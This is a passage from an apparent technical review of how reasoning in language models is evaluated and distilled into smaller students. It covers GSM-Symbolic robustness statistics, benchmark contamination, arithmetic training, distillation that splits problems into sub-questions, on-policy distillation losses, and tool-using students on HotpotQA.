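The variation between sets is about what chance would produce. For a model that solves 85% of such problems, the standard error on a set of 100 is about 3.6 points, and the best and worst of 50 independent sets would typically be about 16 points apart. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov make this argument in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a 2025 post in the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR. They point out that the observed spread was, if anything, smaller than expected, probably because all 50 sets share the same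 templates. Expecting a model to get every version of a problem right or every version wrong assumes that it never makes arithmetic mistakes.

The same objection applies to the drop from the original problems, because the original score comes from only 100 questions. When Ivanova and colleagues tested each of the 25 models separately, three did significantly worse on the rewrites, one did significantly better, and 21 showed no clear difference. Taken together, the models showed some evidence of a decline. But the drop on problems with irrelevant remarks was significant for every model.

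Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and found a significant change for 8 of them after allowing for some templates being harder than others. The other 12 may not be fully robust either, because a real drop of a few points could easily go unnoticed with only 100 original problems. But these results fall far short of showing a general failure of reasoning.

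### Weak reasoning or weak calculation?

Mirzadeh and colleagues meant to keep the new numbers close to the old ones, but Długosz and colleagues found that the rewrites contain systematically larger numbers. In one template, a child has 62 toys in the original problem and between 100 and 500 in the rewrites, so the template can't generate the original.

Ivanova and colleagues estimated how much the larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic affect arithmetic. They measured how often two models got plain additions right, depending on the number of digits, and used those rates to calculate the chance of getting all three operations in the toy problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the chance was 82.1% with the published range of numbers and 86.6% with smaller numbers, closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9 points the model lost between the originals and GSM-Symbolic. For Llama3-8B,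 the difference was only 0.8 points. The toy problem is one template out of 100, chosen because it appears in the paper, so the match for Phi-3.5-mini may be partly luck.

When Długosz and colleagues accounted for the size of the numbers across all the templates, four of the eight significant drops stopped being significant. They also tried different prompts with these eight models, including two that asked for a short Python program so that the computer would do the arithmetic. With the Python prompts, only Phi-3.5-mini still showed a significant drop, which was barely significant and appeared with just one of the two prompts.

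That result is weaker evidence of poor calculation than it seems, because most of the drops also stopped being significant when the prompt's worked examples were reworded and the model still did its own sums. Some of these models may depend on a familiar prompt format as much as on familiar numbers.

A more direct way to separate the two explanations is to improve a model's arithmetic and see whether its score falls less. In *Integrating Arithmetic Learning Improves Mathematical Reasoning in Smaller Models*, Gangwar, Bhat and Kani (2025) used a program to generate nearly 1.3 million calculations. They trained GPT2-Large, a small, old OpenAI model, on a general collection of instructions, once with these calculations mixed in and once without. They then changed only the numbers in the GSM-Symbolic templates.

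| GPT2-Large | Original problems (%) | New numbers (%) | Drop (points) | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without arithmetic training | 15.3 | 8.5 | 6.8 | 44.4 |
| With arithmetic training | 22.0 | 16.3 | 5.7 | 25.9 |

The relative drop shrank from 44.4% to 25.9%, which Gangwar and colleagues emphasise, but the drop in points barely changed. The percentage shrank mainly because the second model started from a higher score. That score comes from only 100 problems, so it could be off by several points. The middle column gives better evidence, since arithmetic training nearly doubled the score on 50 sets of new numbers.

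They also tried arithmetic training on distilled students. Mistral-7B wrote 64 solutions to each GSM8K training problem, which left about 175,000 distinct solutions after those with wrong answers and duplicates were removed. FlanT5-Large scored 22.4% on GSM8K after training on these solutions alone, and 27.7% when it was trained on arithmetic first. The gains were larger on other collections of word problems, from 23.2% to 33.3% on SVAMP and from 45.0% to 73.3% on MultiArith. Scores barely changed when all calculations that appear in the GSM8K test, except single-digit ones, were removed from the arithmetic exercises, so the students hadn't just memorised the calculations they needed.

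In one of their examples, Dylan buys 38 chicken sausages and 6 more fish sausages than chicken sausages. A FlanT5 student without the extra arithmetic training set the problem up correctly but got both sums wrong, writing 6 + 38 = 42 and then 38 + 42 = 74. After the training, it gave the correct sums, 44 and 82. Arithmetic errors also lowered the scores of the T5 students taught by PaLM, which rose by 16 points when a calculator redid their sums.

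Still, arithmetic practice didn't replace practice with problems. When Gangwar and colleagues removed a tenth of the general instructions to make room for the calculations, GPT2-Large's GSM8K score fell from 16.3% to 12.6%, below the 15.0% it had reached with no arithmetic training at all. (These scores come from the full test and from single responses, so they differ from those in the table.)

For small students, a drop in score after the numbers in a problem are changed is mostly weak evidence about reasoning, because poor calculation produces the same drop. Subtracting the small kiwis is a different kind of mistake, because the model calculated correctly but should not have subtracted them at all. More arithmetic practice would not have prevented it.

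### Test problems in the training data

Rewritten problems can also be harder for a model that has seen the originals. GSM8K has been public since 2021, so its test problems may well be in models' training data. Such contamination raises scores on the originals more than on the rewrites.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, measured how far scores fall on new problems that are no harder. They built GSM1k, a new test that matches GSM8K in style and difficulty, and kept it private so that developers couldn't train on it. Some models scored lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and several families did so at almost every size. The models most likely to reproduce the text of GSM8K problems tended to show larger gaps, as one would expect if they had memorised some of those problems.

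The first version of the paper put the largest drop at 13%, and the revised version puts it at 8%. The leading models showed little or no drop. Even the model families with the largest drops could solve many of the new problems, which they can't have memorised. If contamination had a similar effect on MetaMath-7B, it would explain only a small part of the 34% drop on GSM-Plus.

Distillation can contaminate a student's training data in a way that developers may overlook. A teacher that has memorised test problems could reproduce them when it writes new training problems. The student would then train on them even if its developers had kept the test set out of their own data. Checking the student's original training text wouldn't reveal this.

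Faulty problems also distort the comparison. One GSM8K problem asks what Watson earned in April if he worked ten hours a day, five days a week, at $10 an hour, with a weekly bonus of $300. The expected answer assumes that April has exactly four weeks, which a careful solver might not do. Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) found in *GSM-SEM* that models sometimes did better when a rewrite specified four weeks.

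They also found GSM-Symbolic problems that have no answer. In one, Andre catches six cod, but the problem gives the weights of only the first, the second and the last. The template had changed the number of fish but not the number of weights. Failing such a problem is not the model's error, but it adds to the apparent drop in the model's score.

Errors in GSM8K itself matter most for models with high scores and hardly matter for a student at 40%. A model that scores 95.4% misses about 61 of the 1,319 problems. If the 1.7% on which Cobbe and colleagues' checkers disagreed is a fair guide, around 22 problems are ambiguous or have wrong answers, and these could account for as many as a third of the misses. GSM8K-Platinum, a corrected version of the test set, was made for this reason.

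### Are the irrelevant remarks really irrelevant?

The remark added to the kiwi problem is clearly irrelevant, but those in other problems may not be. Apple never released the problems with irrelevant remarks, so nobody else can check them. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes an attempt to recreate them. Claude Opus 4.6 added a remark to each of 945 problems, then GPT-5.5 judged whether each remark could reasonably affect the answer and accepted only 117 as irrelevant.

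In one rejected remark, three of a basketball player's shots turned out to be worth two points, not three. A solver could reasonably change the total after reading that. An accepted remark mentioned a discount on purchases of 50 or more items, in a problem where the customer buys fewer.

On all 945 problems, scores fell about as much as in 2024, when GPT-4o dropped from 94.9% to 63.0%. On the accepted problems alone, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no loss. GPT-4o is the same model that Mirzadeh and colleagues had tested, so its earlier drop seems to have come largely from ambiguous problems.

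The audit may have overcorrected by leaving the 117 easiest problems, since a remark that one strong model confidently calls irrelevant is probably easy for other strong models to ignore. When Opus 4.6 judged the problems instead, it disagreed with GPT-5.5 on many of them, but the drops again disappeared. These results don't rule out drops for small students, because the smallest model in the rerun was Haiku 4.5.

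### Newer models

Singh and colleagues rewrote the stories more thoroughly while keeping the numbers and the answer. A problem about a spreading infection might become one about a rumour. They rewrote the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic, along with the GSM-Symbolic and GSM-Plus versions of those problems, except for GSM-Plus's missing-fact variation. The table shows the average relative drop for 14 model configurations, including Llama 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1.

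| Rewrite | Average relative drop (%) |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.7 |
| GSM-Symbolic | 2.4 |
| New story | 3.3 |
| GSM-Plus | 5.2 |
| GSM-Symbolic with new story | 8.5 |
| GSM-Plus with new story | 13.5 |

These models have little trouble with any one kind of change. The drops in the last two rows are larger, but the selection of problems exaggerates them. Singh and colleagues tested three other models on the new stories and discarded many that all three had solved, but they did not filter the original problems this way. On the new stories alone, the average loss was 2.3 points with every rewrite included, 4.0 points with the filter used for the table, and 12.0 points when they discarded all of those the three models had solved.

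A few of the new stories also add a step. In one version of a shopping problem, the customer has $11 left out of $1,100. In another she has 1% left, so the solver must first work out how much that is.

The effects differ from model to model. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, August 2026) made mild to severe changes to the same 100 problems and tested four models on 4,473 of the altered versions. The scores below count severe changes more heavily than mild ones, so small differences from the original score mean little.

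| Model | Original (%) | Reworded (%) | Typing errors (%) | Irrelevant sentences (%) | Padding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0 | 96.5 | 98.9 | 96.6 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3 | 91.7 | 93.5 | 94.7 | 93.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.3 | 86.7 | 85.3 | 68.3 | 64.8 |
| Phi-4-mini | 72.3 | 68.5 | 47.2 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

The first two models handle all of these changes well. GPT-4o mini does badly when the problem contains even a little extra material. Phi-4-mini, the smallest and weakest of the four, ignores extra material but can't handle misspelled text. Weak models evidently don't all fail in the same way, and an average over several kinds of change would hide that. Golsefid kept the numbers fixed, so the results don't show how Phi-4-mini would handle new numbers.

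All four models also recognised missing information in at least 92% of cases, but they did much worse with impossible premises. The three larger models usually did the arithmetic and gave a number, objecting only 7% to 8% of the time. Phi-4-mini objected in 47% of cases.

More models of the size that developers use as students have been tested on the full GSM-Plus. Srivastava, Cao and Wang (2025), in *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models*, report that Qwen2.5-3B fell from 84.74% on GSM8K to 68.33% on GSM-Plus, and Llama-3.1-8B from 83.45% to 67.10%. Each lost a little under 20% of its GSM8K score. Qwen2.5-32B lost 13%, falling from 95.40% to 82.71%. Small models are still more fragile, but Qwen2.5-3B scores higher than MetaMath-70B on both tests with less than a twentieth of the parameters.

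Srivastava and colleagues also tested a Llama-3.1-8B model with many of its weights removed. Developers usually repair such models by distillation, and according to Srivastava and colleagues they mostly train on GSM8K. The reduced model scored 51.86% on GSM8K and 35.17% on GSM-Plus. It kept 62% of the full model's score on the original problems and 52% on the variations, so the loss again looked smaller on GSM8K.

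## Splitting a problem into steps and answering the steps, distilled separately

A student model can fail a GSM8K problem by planning the wrong steps or by carrying out the right ones badly, and rewriting the problem doesn't fully separate the two causes. In *Divide-or-Conquer?*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2024) at Apple used a more direct method, giving planning and answering to different models and distilling them one at a time.

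### One model asks and another answers

A splitter reads the problem and writes up to three sub-questions. An answerer then gets the problem and all the sub-questions, answers them in order and gives a final answer. The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the student was Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters. Either role could go to the teacher, to Vicuna as released, or to a copy of Vicuna trained on the teacher's output in that role.

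Wu and colleagues used two datasets besides GSM8K. DROP pairs passages with questions, many of which require counting, adding or comparing. Bamboogle has 125 handwritten questions and no accompanying documents. Each question combines two simpler ones, such as which bridge is the longest in the world and when it opened.

One DROP passage describes an American football game, and the question is how many field goals both teams kicked in the first half. The released Vicuna model generated subquestions about which teams played, what the scores were and who led at the end. After distillation, its subquestions were how many first-half field goals the Raiders kicked and how many the Texans kicked.

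The table gives the main scores. DROP's are F1 scores.

| Splitter | Answerer | GSM8K | DROP | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Teacher | 65.13 | 55.73 | 54.4 |
| Distilled student | Teacher | 67.02 | 55.19 | 52.0 |
| Untrained student | Teacher | 62.93 | 47.13 | 48.8 |
| Teacher | Distilled student | 48.98 | 13.37 | 31.2 |
| Teacher | Untrained student | 28.13 | 21.29 | 32.8 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that splitting is easier to distil than answering. On all three datasets, the distilled splitter did about as well as the teacher, while the distilled answerer fell far short. Training made the answerer worse on DROP, widening its gap with the teacher by 23%, and changed its score on Bamboogle by two questions.

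The comparison makes the distilled splitter look better than it should, though, because the untrained splitter was already close to the teacher, only 2.2 points behind on GSM8K. Training the splitter added 4.1 points on that test, while training the answerer added 20.9 and closed 56% of a much wider gap. The clearest evidence for distilled splitting comes from DROP, where the student closed 94% of an 8.6-point gap. The Bamboogle gain is only four questions, and when Wu and colleagues repeated that test with Mistral-7B, the distilled splitter scored slightly lower than the untrained one (55.2% against 56.8%).

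A strong answerer can also hide poor splitting, because it is given the original problem and may solve it even with poor sub-questions. As the answerer on a subset of GSM8K, GPT-4 scored 90.5% with the teacher's sub-questions and 88.5% with the untrained Vicuna's.

### Does answering fail for lack of knowledge?

Wu and colleagues argue that the difference arises because splitting a question is a general skill that a few demonstrations can convey, while answering takes a lot of world knowledge, which is hard to compress into a small model. This may well be true of Bamboogle, but it can't be the whole explanation for DROP, because the passage supplies the facts and the student did better with the same passages before training.

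They also suggest that the answerer loses track of which question it is answering. In one GSM8K problem, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half as much white. A distilled answerer correctly found 2 bolts of blue and 1 of white. The third sub-question nearly repeated the second, and the answerer then calculated a total of 4 and gave a final answer of 12 instead of 3.

To test this, they trained another answerer on the teacher's final answers alone, without the answers to the sub-questions.

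| What the answerer learned to write | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to the sub-questions, then the final answer | 48.98 | 13.37 |
| Final answer only | 5.46 | 53.17 |

On DROP, the second student came within 3 points of the teacher. Both students used the same model, teacher and passages, so the first student's failure came from the form of its training text. DROP answers are often words copied from the passage, and Wu and colleagues think the extra answers disrupted this copying. The pattern was the opposite on GSM8K, because a student that writes only the final number has to do all the arithmetic internally, as did the T5 students trained on answers alone.

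DROP may be a poor test of step-by-step reasoning. An answerer trained on the dataset's correct final answers, without intermediate answers, scored 72.55 with the teacher's sub-questions and 72.29 without sub-questions.

### From one dataset to the other

Wu and colleagues also used DROP to test students trained on GSM8K, and GSM8K to test students trained on DROP. In each test, the student either split the problem or answered the steps, and the teacher did the other job. These students had an advantage in training, because Wu and colleagues used the datasets' correct answers to filter the splitter's training examples and to replace the teacher's final answers in the answerer's examples.

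| Training and test | Splitter: untrained → distilled | Answerer: untrained → distilled |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, then DROP | 47.13 → 51.05 | 21.29 → 7.98 |
| DROP, then GSM8K | 62.93 → 63.15 | 28.13 → 11.30 |

The splitter trained on arithmetic closed almost half of the gap on DROP, so it had learned something general about asking useful questions. The splitter trained on DROP raised the arithmetic score by about three problems, too few to show transfer, but it did no harm. Both answerers scored less than half of what they had before training.

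This resembles the collapse of the FlanT5 students outside arithmetic, and the form of the output may again be part of the reason. A splitter writes up to three questions for any dataset, but a good answer is a calculation on GSM8K and usually a few words on DROP. The splitters had also become specialised. A distilled splitter that Wu and colleagues used to answer questions scored 5.99% on GSM8K, compared with 28.35% for the untrained Vicuna.

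### Much smaller students on GSM8K

Shridhar, Stolfo and Sachan (2022), in *Distilling Reasoning Capabilities into Smaller Language Models*, had already trained one student to ask sub-questions and another to answer them. Their students were GPT-2 models, and the largest one they tested on GSM8K had 774 million parameters. The teacher, GPT-3, wrote a sub-question for each step of GSM8K's human-written solutions.

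| Training of the 774-million-parameter student | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 4.62 |
| Human-written solutions | 14.10 |
| One student that asks and answers | 13.25 |
| One student that asks, another that answers | 17.89 |
| GPT-3 asks, a student answers | 21.08 |

Two student models, one trained to split the problem into steps and the other to answer them, did better than one student doing both, but the pair also has twice as many parameters. Replacing GPT-3's questions with a student's lowered the score by 3.2 points, a relative drop of 15%. Part of that loss may be because GPT-3 had access to the human solution when it wrote its questions.

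Planning was difficult for a model this small. The asking student wrote the right number of sub-questions for only 42% of problems, but for 80% when it was also given the equations from the solution. Since new problems come without solutions, Shridhar and colleagues trained a third model to predict the equations. But the equations already provide much of the plan, so the asking student was no longer learning to split problems by itself.

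They also tried a student that wrote the whole chain without sub-questions. It scored 8.18%, which they take as evidence that a student needs the sub-questions. But ordinary training on human-written solutions, which also have no sub-questions, gave 14.10%, so the special training method seems to have caused the low score.

In *Distilling LLMs' Decomposition Abilities into Compact Language Models*, Tarasov and Shridhar (2024) trained GPT-2 splitters with up to 345 million parameters on ChatGPT's sub-questions for GSM8K. With ChatGPT answering, the score was 57.6% using the best splitter's sub-questions and 68.2% using ChatGPT's own. With Mistral-7B answering, the scores were 29.3% and 44.6%. The distilled splitter thus retained 84% of the score with ChatGPT answering, but only 66% with Mistral-7B, the weaker model. This supports the suspicion that GPT-3.5 made up for some bad splitting in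 Wu's experiments.

Whether a split is good also depends on the answerer. In experiments on writing short programs, *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026) compares a splitter trained for a particular answerer with one trained only to copy reference sub-goals. The splitter trained for its answerer led to more solved tasks, although its sub-goals matched the reference ones at most half as often.

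### On-policy distillation

In these experiments, "answering" covers recalling facts, calculating and combining the results. To find out which of these a student learns from its teacher, a researcher has to control what the student already knows. The best experiment of this kind so far uses on-policy distillation.

A student trained on its teacher's text is trained only on situations the teacher reaches. If the student makes an early mistake, it has to continue from text unlike any in its training. On-policy distillation avoids this because the teacher scores text the student wrote, including its mistakes. Lu (2025), in *On-Policy Distillation*, compares ordinary distillation to watching a chess grandmaster, whose positions a beginner will rarely reach, and on-policy distillation to having a teacher grade each of one's own moves.

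On GSM8K, Agarwal and colleagues started with FlanT5 students already trained on PaLM traces collected by Magister and colleagues. Further training on text the students generated consistently gave better results than training on the fixed traces or a mixture of the two.

The usual loss is the reverse KL, which weights each token by the student's own probability for it, so a token that the student would almost never write hardly affects the loss. The effect on learning is clear from how strongly one training step pushes up the raw score of a token $v$, to which the teacher gives the probability $P_T(v)$ and the student $P_S(v)$:

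$$\text{forward KL: } P_T(v) - P_S(v) \qquad\quad \text{reverse KL: } P_S(v)\left[\log\frac{P_T(v)}{P_S(v)} + D\right]$$

Here $D$ is the reverse KL at that position. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the teacher gives the right one a probability of 0.99 while the student gives it 0.001. The forward KL pushes the right answer up with a strength of 0.989, and the reverse KL with about 0.011, which is about 86 times weaker.

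Many developers use a version that needs less compute because it scores only the token the student generated. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, point out that it has the same weakness. It can discourage a wrong token, but it does little to directly raise the probability of a better token that the student rates as very unlikely.

### Facts that nobody could work out

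Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, replaced facts with random tables. Each table assigns a digit to every pair of digits without following a rule, so a model has to memorise it. A query applies one table to two four-digit numbers, position by position. For example, their first table turns 1234 and 5678 into 8495, because it assigns 8 to the pair 1 and 5, 4 to the pair 2 and 6, and so on.

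A longer problem combines several queries. Write $a \circ_1 b$ for table 1 applied to $a$ and $b$. The same three tables can form a chain or a tree:

$$\text{chain: } ((a \circ_1 b) \circ_2 c) \circ_3 d \qquad\qquad \text{tree: } (a \circ_1 b) \circ_3 (c \circ_2 d)$$

In a chain, each step uses the result of the step before it. In a tree, the model has to finish one branch, work through the other, and then go back for the first branch's result.

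The experiment had four stages:

1. Each student learned 20 of the 25 tables and practised chains. It then knew those tables well but failed on nearly all trees and on the five remaining tables.
2. Copies of the student became its teachers. One copy also learned the five new tables, another learned to solve trees with the old tables, and a third learned both.
3. The original student trained on-policy under one of these teachers, with the reverse KL.
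4. The tests used the new tables on their own, and trees with the old tables. Some of the trees had shapes that had appeared in neither the teacher's training nor the student's.

Tang and Yang used four models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters. The teachers were the same size as their students, so a lack of capacity can't explain what failed to transfer.

Students taught by the model that could solve trees solved 79.10% of trees with unseen shapes on average, compared with 0.72% when the teacher was an unchanged copy of the student. Students taught by the model that knew the new tables correctly answered only 13.12% of single queries about those tables and scored 0.54% on chains made up entirely of new tables.

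A student that lacked the tables wrote its steps in the right order but with wrong numbers. A student that had learned the tables but not trees looked up every value correctly, then worked from left to right as if the tree were a chain.

The direction of the KL made a large difference for facts. With the forward KL, accuracy on single queries about new tables rose from 10.95% to 54.10% for Qwen3-4B, and from 32.95% to 94.10% for Gemma-2-2B. Whether the student or the teacher had written the training text made little difference. For trees, the direction mattered little, at least for Qwen3-4B, which scored 76.8% with the reverse KL and 76.4% with the forward KL. Students usually did better on trees when trained on their own text.

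The title of the paper overstates the result for facts, because a query counts as correct only if all four digits are right. If a student has learned a share $f$ of a table's entries, it gets about $f^4$ of the queries right. The reverse-KL scores then correspond to

$$f \approx 0.1095^{1/4} \approx 0.58 \qquad\text{and}\qquad f \approx 0.3295^{1/4} \approx 0.76$$

for Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-2B. So the students may have learned more than half of the entries, when guessing would give a tenth. In one of the published mistakes, the student wrote 0135 instead of 8135, with three digits out of four correct.

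Digits may also be unusually easy to learn with reverse KL. An unsure student gives the right digit a probability of perhaps 0.1, which is enough for a strong training signal. But a student that has never heard of a person gives that person's name almost no probability, so the signal is weak.

Tang and Yang's test on real questions is consistent with this. They collected 809 questions about facts from 2026, too recent for the student, Qwen3-4B-Base, to have seen. A teacher trained on the answers scored 84.55%. The student scored 11.25% before on-policy distillation with the reverse KL on the same questions, and 9.64% after. Tang and Yang did not test the forward KL on these questions, so whether changing the loss would have helped is unknown.

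The corresponding result for reasoning is weaker. With a teacher trained on competition mathematics, the student's accuracy on 201 new problems rose from 17.41% to 23.88%. This gain of 13 problems comes from a single run and is within the margin of error, which is about 8 points assuming the two results are independent. The evidence that composition transfers comes mainly from the trees, all of which had seven steps. The experiment therefore shows that students can handle new shapes, but it doesn't show that they can handle longer problems, on which T5 XXL had failed completely when joining last letters.

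The forward KL does not reliably fix missing facts either. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) covers an earlier stage, between a model's general training and its final tuning. Distilling with either direction of the KL improved reasoning but worsened factual recall, compared with ordinary training on the same kind of text.

### Arithmetic and closed-book questions

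A rough model shows what to expect on the two benchmarks. Suppose that a student combines facts correctly with probability $c$, knows each fact with probability $k$, and needs $h$ facts. If these are independent, it answers correctly with probability

$$p = c\,k^{h}$$

On GSM8K, each problem states nearly all the facts needed, so $k$ is close to 1 and any improvement in $c$ raises the score by almost as much. Weak calculation still lowers the score, as it did for the T5 students, but training can improve that too.

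In a closed-book multi-hop question, the student has to supply both facts itself. If distillation raises $c$ from 0.5 to 0.9 while $k$ stays at 0.5, the score rises from 12.5% to 22.5%, a gain of 10 points. If documents raise $k$ to 0.95, the same improvement in $c$ raises the score from 45% to 81%, a gain of 36 points, even though the student has learned the same amount.

Ordinary chain-of-thought distillation should teach some facts, since training on the teacher's text raises the probability of unlikely tokens, much as the forward KL does. But it can teach only the facts that appear in the traces. Tang and Yang tested their students on the same facts used in distillation, whereas new multi-hop questions will mostly require other facts.

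One way round this is to distil the planning and leave the facts to a search engine. In *Distilling Reasoning Without Knowledge*, Kietkajornrit, Tarifi and Asgharbeygi (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on plans that GPT-5.2 had written for 1,596 questions, 100 of them from HotpotQA. The plans listed what to look up but not the answers. On SEAL-0, a set of 111 very hard questions, the system scored 10.8% with the trained planner and 6.3% when the same model planned from instructions alone. The difference is five questions, which is too few to show that the training helped.

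HotpotQA allows a better test because the same student can answer the same kind of question with and without documents. If distillation mainly teaches composition, its benefit should be clearly larger with documents. An equally large gain without documents would suggest that the student had learned facts, or that many of the questions don't need two facts.

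## Qwen students on HotpotQA, with and without search

*Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) compared distilled students on HotpotQA with and without documents. The teacher was a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, and the students were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion. Some students learned from ordinary reasoning traces, and others from records of the teacher reasoning, searching Wikipedia and running Python code.

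Both groups started from the same 1,000 hard HotpotQA questions and 2,000 MATH problems. The teacher answered each one once, and Kang and colleagues discarded every solution that ended in a wrong answer, leaving about 2,000 examples for each group. The tool-using students had roughly 590 HotpotQA examples and the others roughly 410, because the teacher solved 59.3% of the HotpotQA training questions with tools and 40.9% from memory.

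### A record of reasoning and searching

Each step of a record has a thought, a piece of code and the output of that code. After training, one student received the question "Who founded the city where the founder of geometry lived?" and worked through it like this:

1. It planned to find the founder of geometry, then his city, then the city's founder. Its code searched for "founder of geometry", and the search returned an article on Euclid.
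2. It searched for where Euclid lived, read a passage that mentions the Library of Alexandria, and settled on Alexandria.
3. It searched for the founder of Alexandria, found Alexander the Great, and gave that as its answer.

Write $x$ for the question, $r_t$ for the thought at step $t$, $a_t$ for the code, and $h_t$ for the whole record before that step, including the outputs of earlier code. The students trained on such records by minimising

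$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t}\log P_S(r_t, a_t \mid x, h_t)$$

The search results appear only in $h_t$, so the student reads them but isn't trained to reproduce them. When a later thought repeats a fact from the results, the student can copy it. A student trained on an ordinary trace has to produce "Alexandria" from memory.

### HotpotQA from memory and with tools

The scores below are percentages of 500 HotpotQA questions.

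| Model | From memory, untrained | From memory, distilled | With tools, untrained | With tools, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.2 | 13.2 | 2.4 | 34.6 |
| 1.5 billion | 17.8 | 23.8 | 8.6 | 43.0 |
| 3 billion | 38.6 | 26.8 | 38.6 | 48.4 |
| 7 billion | 29.2 | 31.0 | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| 32 billion (teacher) | 36.8 | – | 56.4 | – |

Training on written reasoning raised the 7-billion-parameter student's score by only 1.8 points, or nine questions. The margin of error is nearly 6 points, treating the two results as independent. The smallest student gained 4.0 points, which is about equal to its margin of error.

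Tools made a much larger difference. The retention ratios from memory and with tools are

$$\text{7 billion: } \frac{31.0}{36.8} \approx 84\%, \quad \frac{51.2}{56.4} \approx 91\% \qquad\qquad \text{0.5 billion: } \frac{13.2}{36.8} \approx 36\%, \quad \frac{34.6}{56.4} \approx 61\%$$

With tools, the smallest student came within about 2 points of what its teacher, 64 times its size, scored from memory.

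The untrained 3-billion-parameter model's score of 38.6% from memory may well be a copying error. It is higher than the teacher's score and far above the 7-billion-parameter model's, and the same number appears in the model's row for tools. If it is an error, it was made before Kang and colleagues calculated the row's average, which is consistent with 38.6. If the number is right, training on written reasoning lowered this student's score by 12 points. It is safer to leave the number out of any calculation of the gap closed.

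GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged the answers, so the scores include whatever mistakes it made and aren't comparable with exact-match scores.

Comparing the students' gains with and without tools doesn't settle whether they learned to combine facts. The smallest student gained 32 points with tools and 4 without, but much of its gain with tools must have come from learning to operate them at all. Before training, it did worse with tools than from memory because models of this size often wrote code that wouldn't run. The 7-billion-parameter model could already operate the tools, and its gain of 4.4 points is within the margin of error.

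### One search or several

Kang and colleagues also trained students on written reasoning with documents from a single search, using the question itself as the query. This separates the benefit of having documents from the benefit of deciding what to look up next. They tested these students on two other sets of multi-hop questions as well. 2WikiMultiHopQA combines Wikipedia text with a database of facts, and MuSiQue chains together two to four simpler questions. Here are the results for the 7-billion-parameter student after distillation:

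| Evidence | HotpotQA (%) | 2WikiMultiHopQA (%) | MuSiQue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 31.0 | 26.8 | 9.0 |
| One search | 42.8 | 27.6 | 6.6 |
| Repeated search and code | 51.2 | 45.2 | 19.6 |

On HotpotQA, a single search accounted for 12 of the 20 points the student gained from tools, and for 16 of the 21 points the smallest student gained. On the other two tests, nearly all of the 7-billion-parameter student's gain came from searching more than once.

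HotpotQA therefore seems to require less planning than the other two. Its questions may contain enough clues for one search to find both paragraphs, or one paragraph may be enough to answer. Kang and colleagues didn't test untrained students with a single search, so it is unclear how much of the 42.8% came from distillation and how much from having the documents.

### GSM-Hard

GSM-Hard takes GSM8K problems and replaces their numbers with much larger ones. The problem still states the facts, so one would expect students to keep more of the teacher's score here than on HotpotQA. With written reasoning the teacher scored 74.6%, the 7-billion-parameter student 67.6% and the smallest student 28.6%. With code the three scores were 76.4%, 72.0% and 31.2%. The retention ratios for all four students are:

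| Student | HotpotQA, memory (%) | GSM-Hard, written (%) | HotpotQA, tools (%) | GSM-Hard, tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 36 | 38 | 61 | 41 |
| 1.5 billion | 65 | 68 | 76 | 72 |
| 3 billion | 73 | 76 | 86 | 84 |
| 7 billion | 84 | 91 | 91 | 94 |

Without tools, the ratios of student to teacher scores on the two tests are surprisingly close. Missing facts still lower the students' scores on HotpotQA, but the teacher lacks many of those facts too, so its score is also lower.

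The students already had most of their GSM-Hard accuracy before distillation. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 66.6% before distillation, a point below its distilled version, and the 3-billion-parameter model fell from 60.2% to 56.8% after it. All four changes are within the margin of error. The mathematics training used MATH problems, so GSM-Hard was out-of-distribution for these students, while HotpotQA was not.

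Python does the large sums exactly, but it raised the smallest student's score by less than 3 points. The remaining mistakes were in setting up the problem and writing the code. In a later version, the student wrote eight candidate actions at each step, discarded those that failed to run and took the most common result. Its score rose from 36.4% to 40.8%, so faulty code explains some of the failures, though 4 points is again within the margin. Kang and colleagues write that their method doesn't directly improve a small model's core reasoning.

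### Students that search too little

Larger students searched more often than smaller ones in Kang's experiments. The smaller ones tended to stick with the first document they found, even when it didn't contain the answer.

Changing the teacher's records could make this worse. Kang and colleagues tried starting each record with the opening of the teacher's ordinary written reasoning. This made the teacher better at mathematics, but the resulting students searched less. Given the question about the founder of geometry, one student named Euclid from memory, then searched for where he lived. It chose an article on Euclid, Ohio, and answered that Moses Cleaveland had founded the city.

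Kang and colleagues present this as a danger of relying on memory. But the recalled fact was correct, and the successful student had sent the same query about where Euclid lived. The failing student chose wrongly among the results, and the successful one may have chosen better because it had just read an article about the mathematician.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Do not Guess*, measured the problem in a newer 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student. They had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher answer 18,000 HotpotQA questions with search and trained the student on the successful records. The student's F1 on 500 test questions rose only from 42.3 to 47.9, compared with 60.3 for the teacher. The student searched 1.89 times per question, while the teacher searched 3.02 times.

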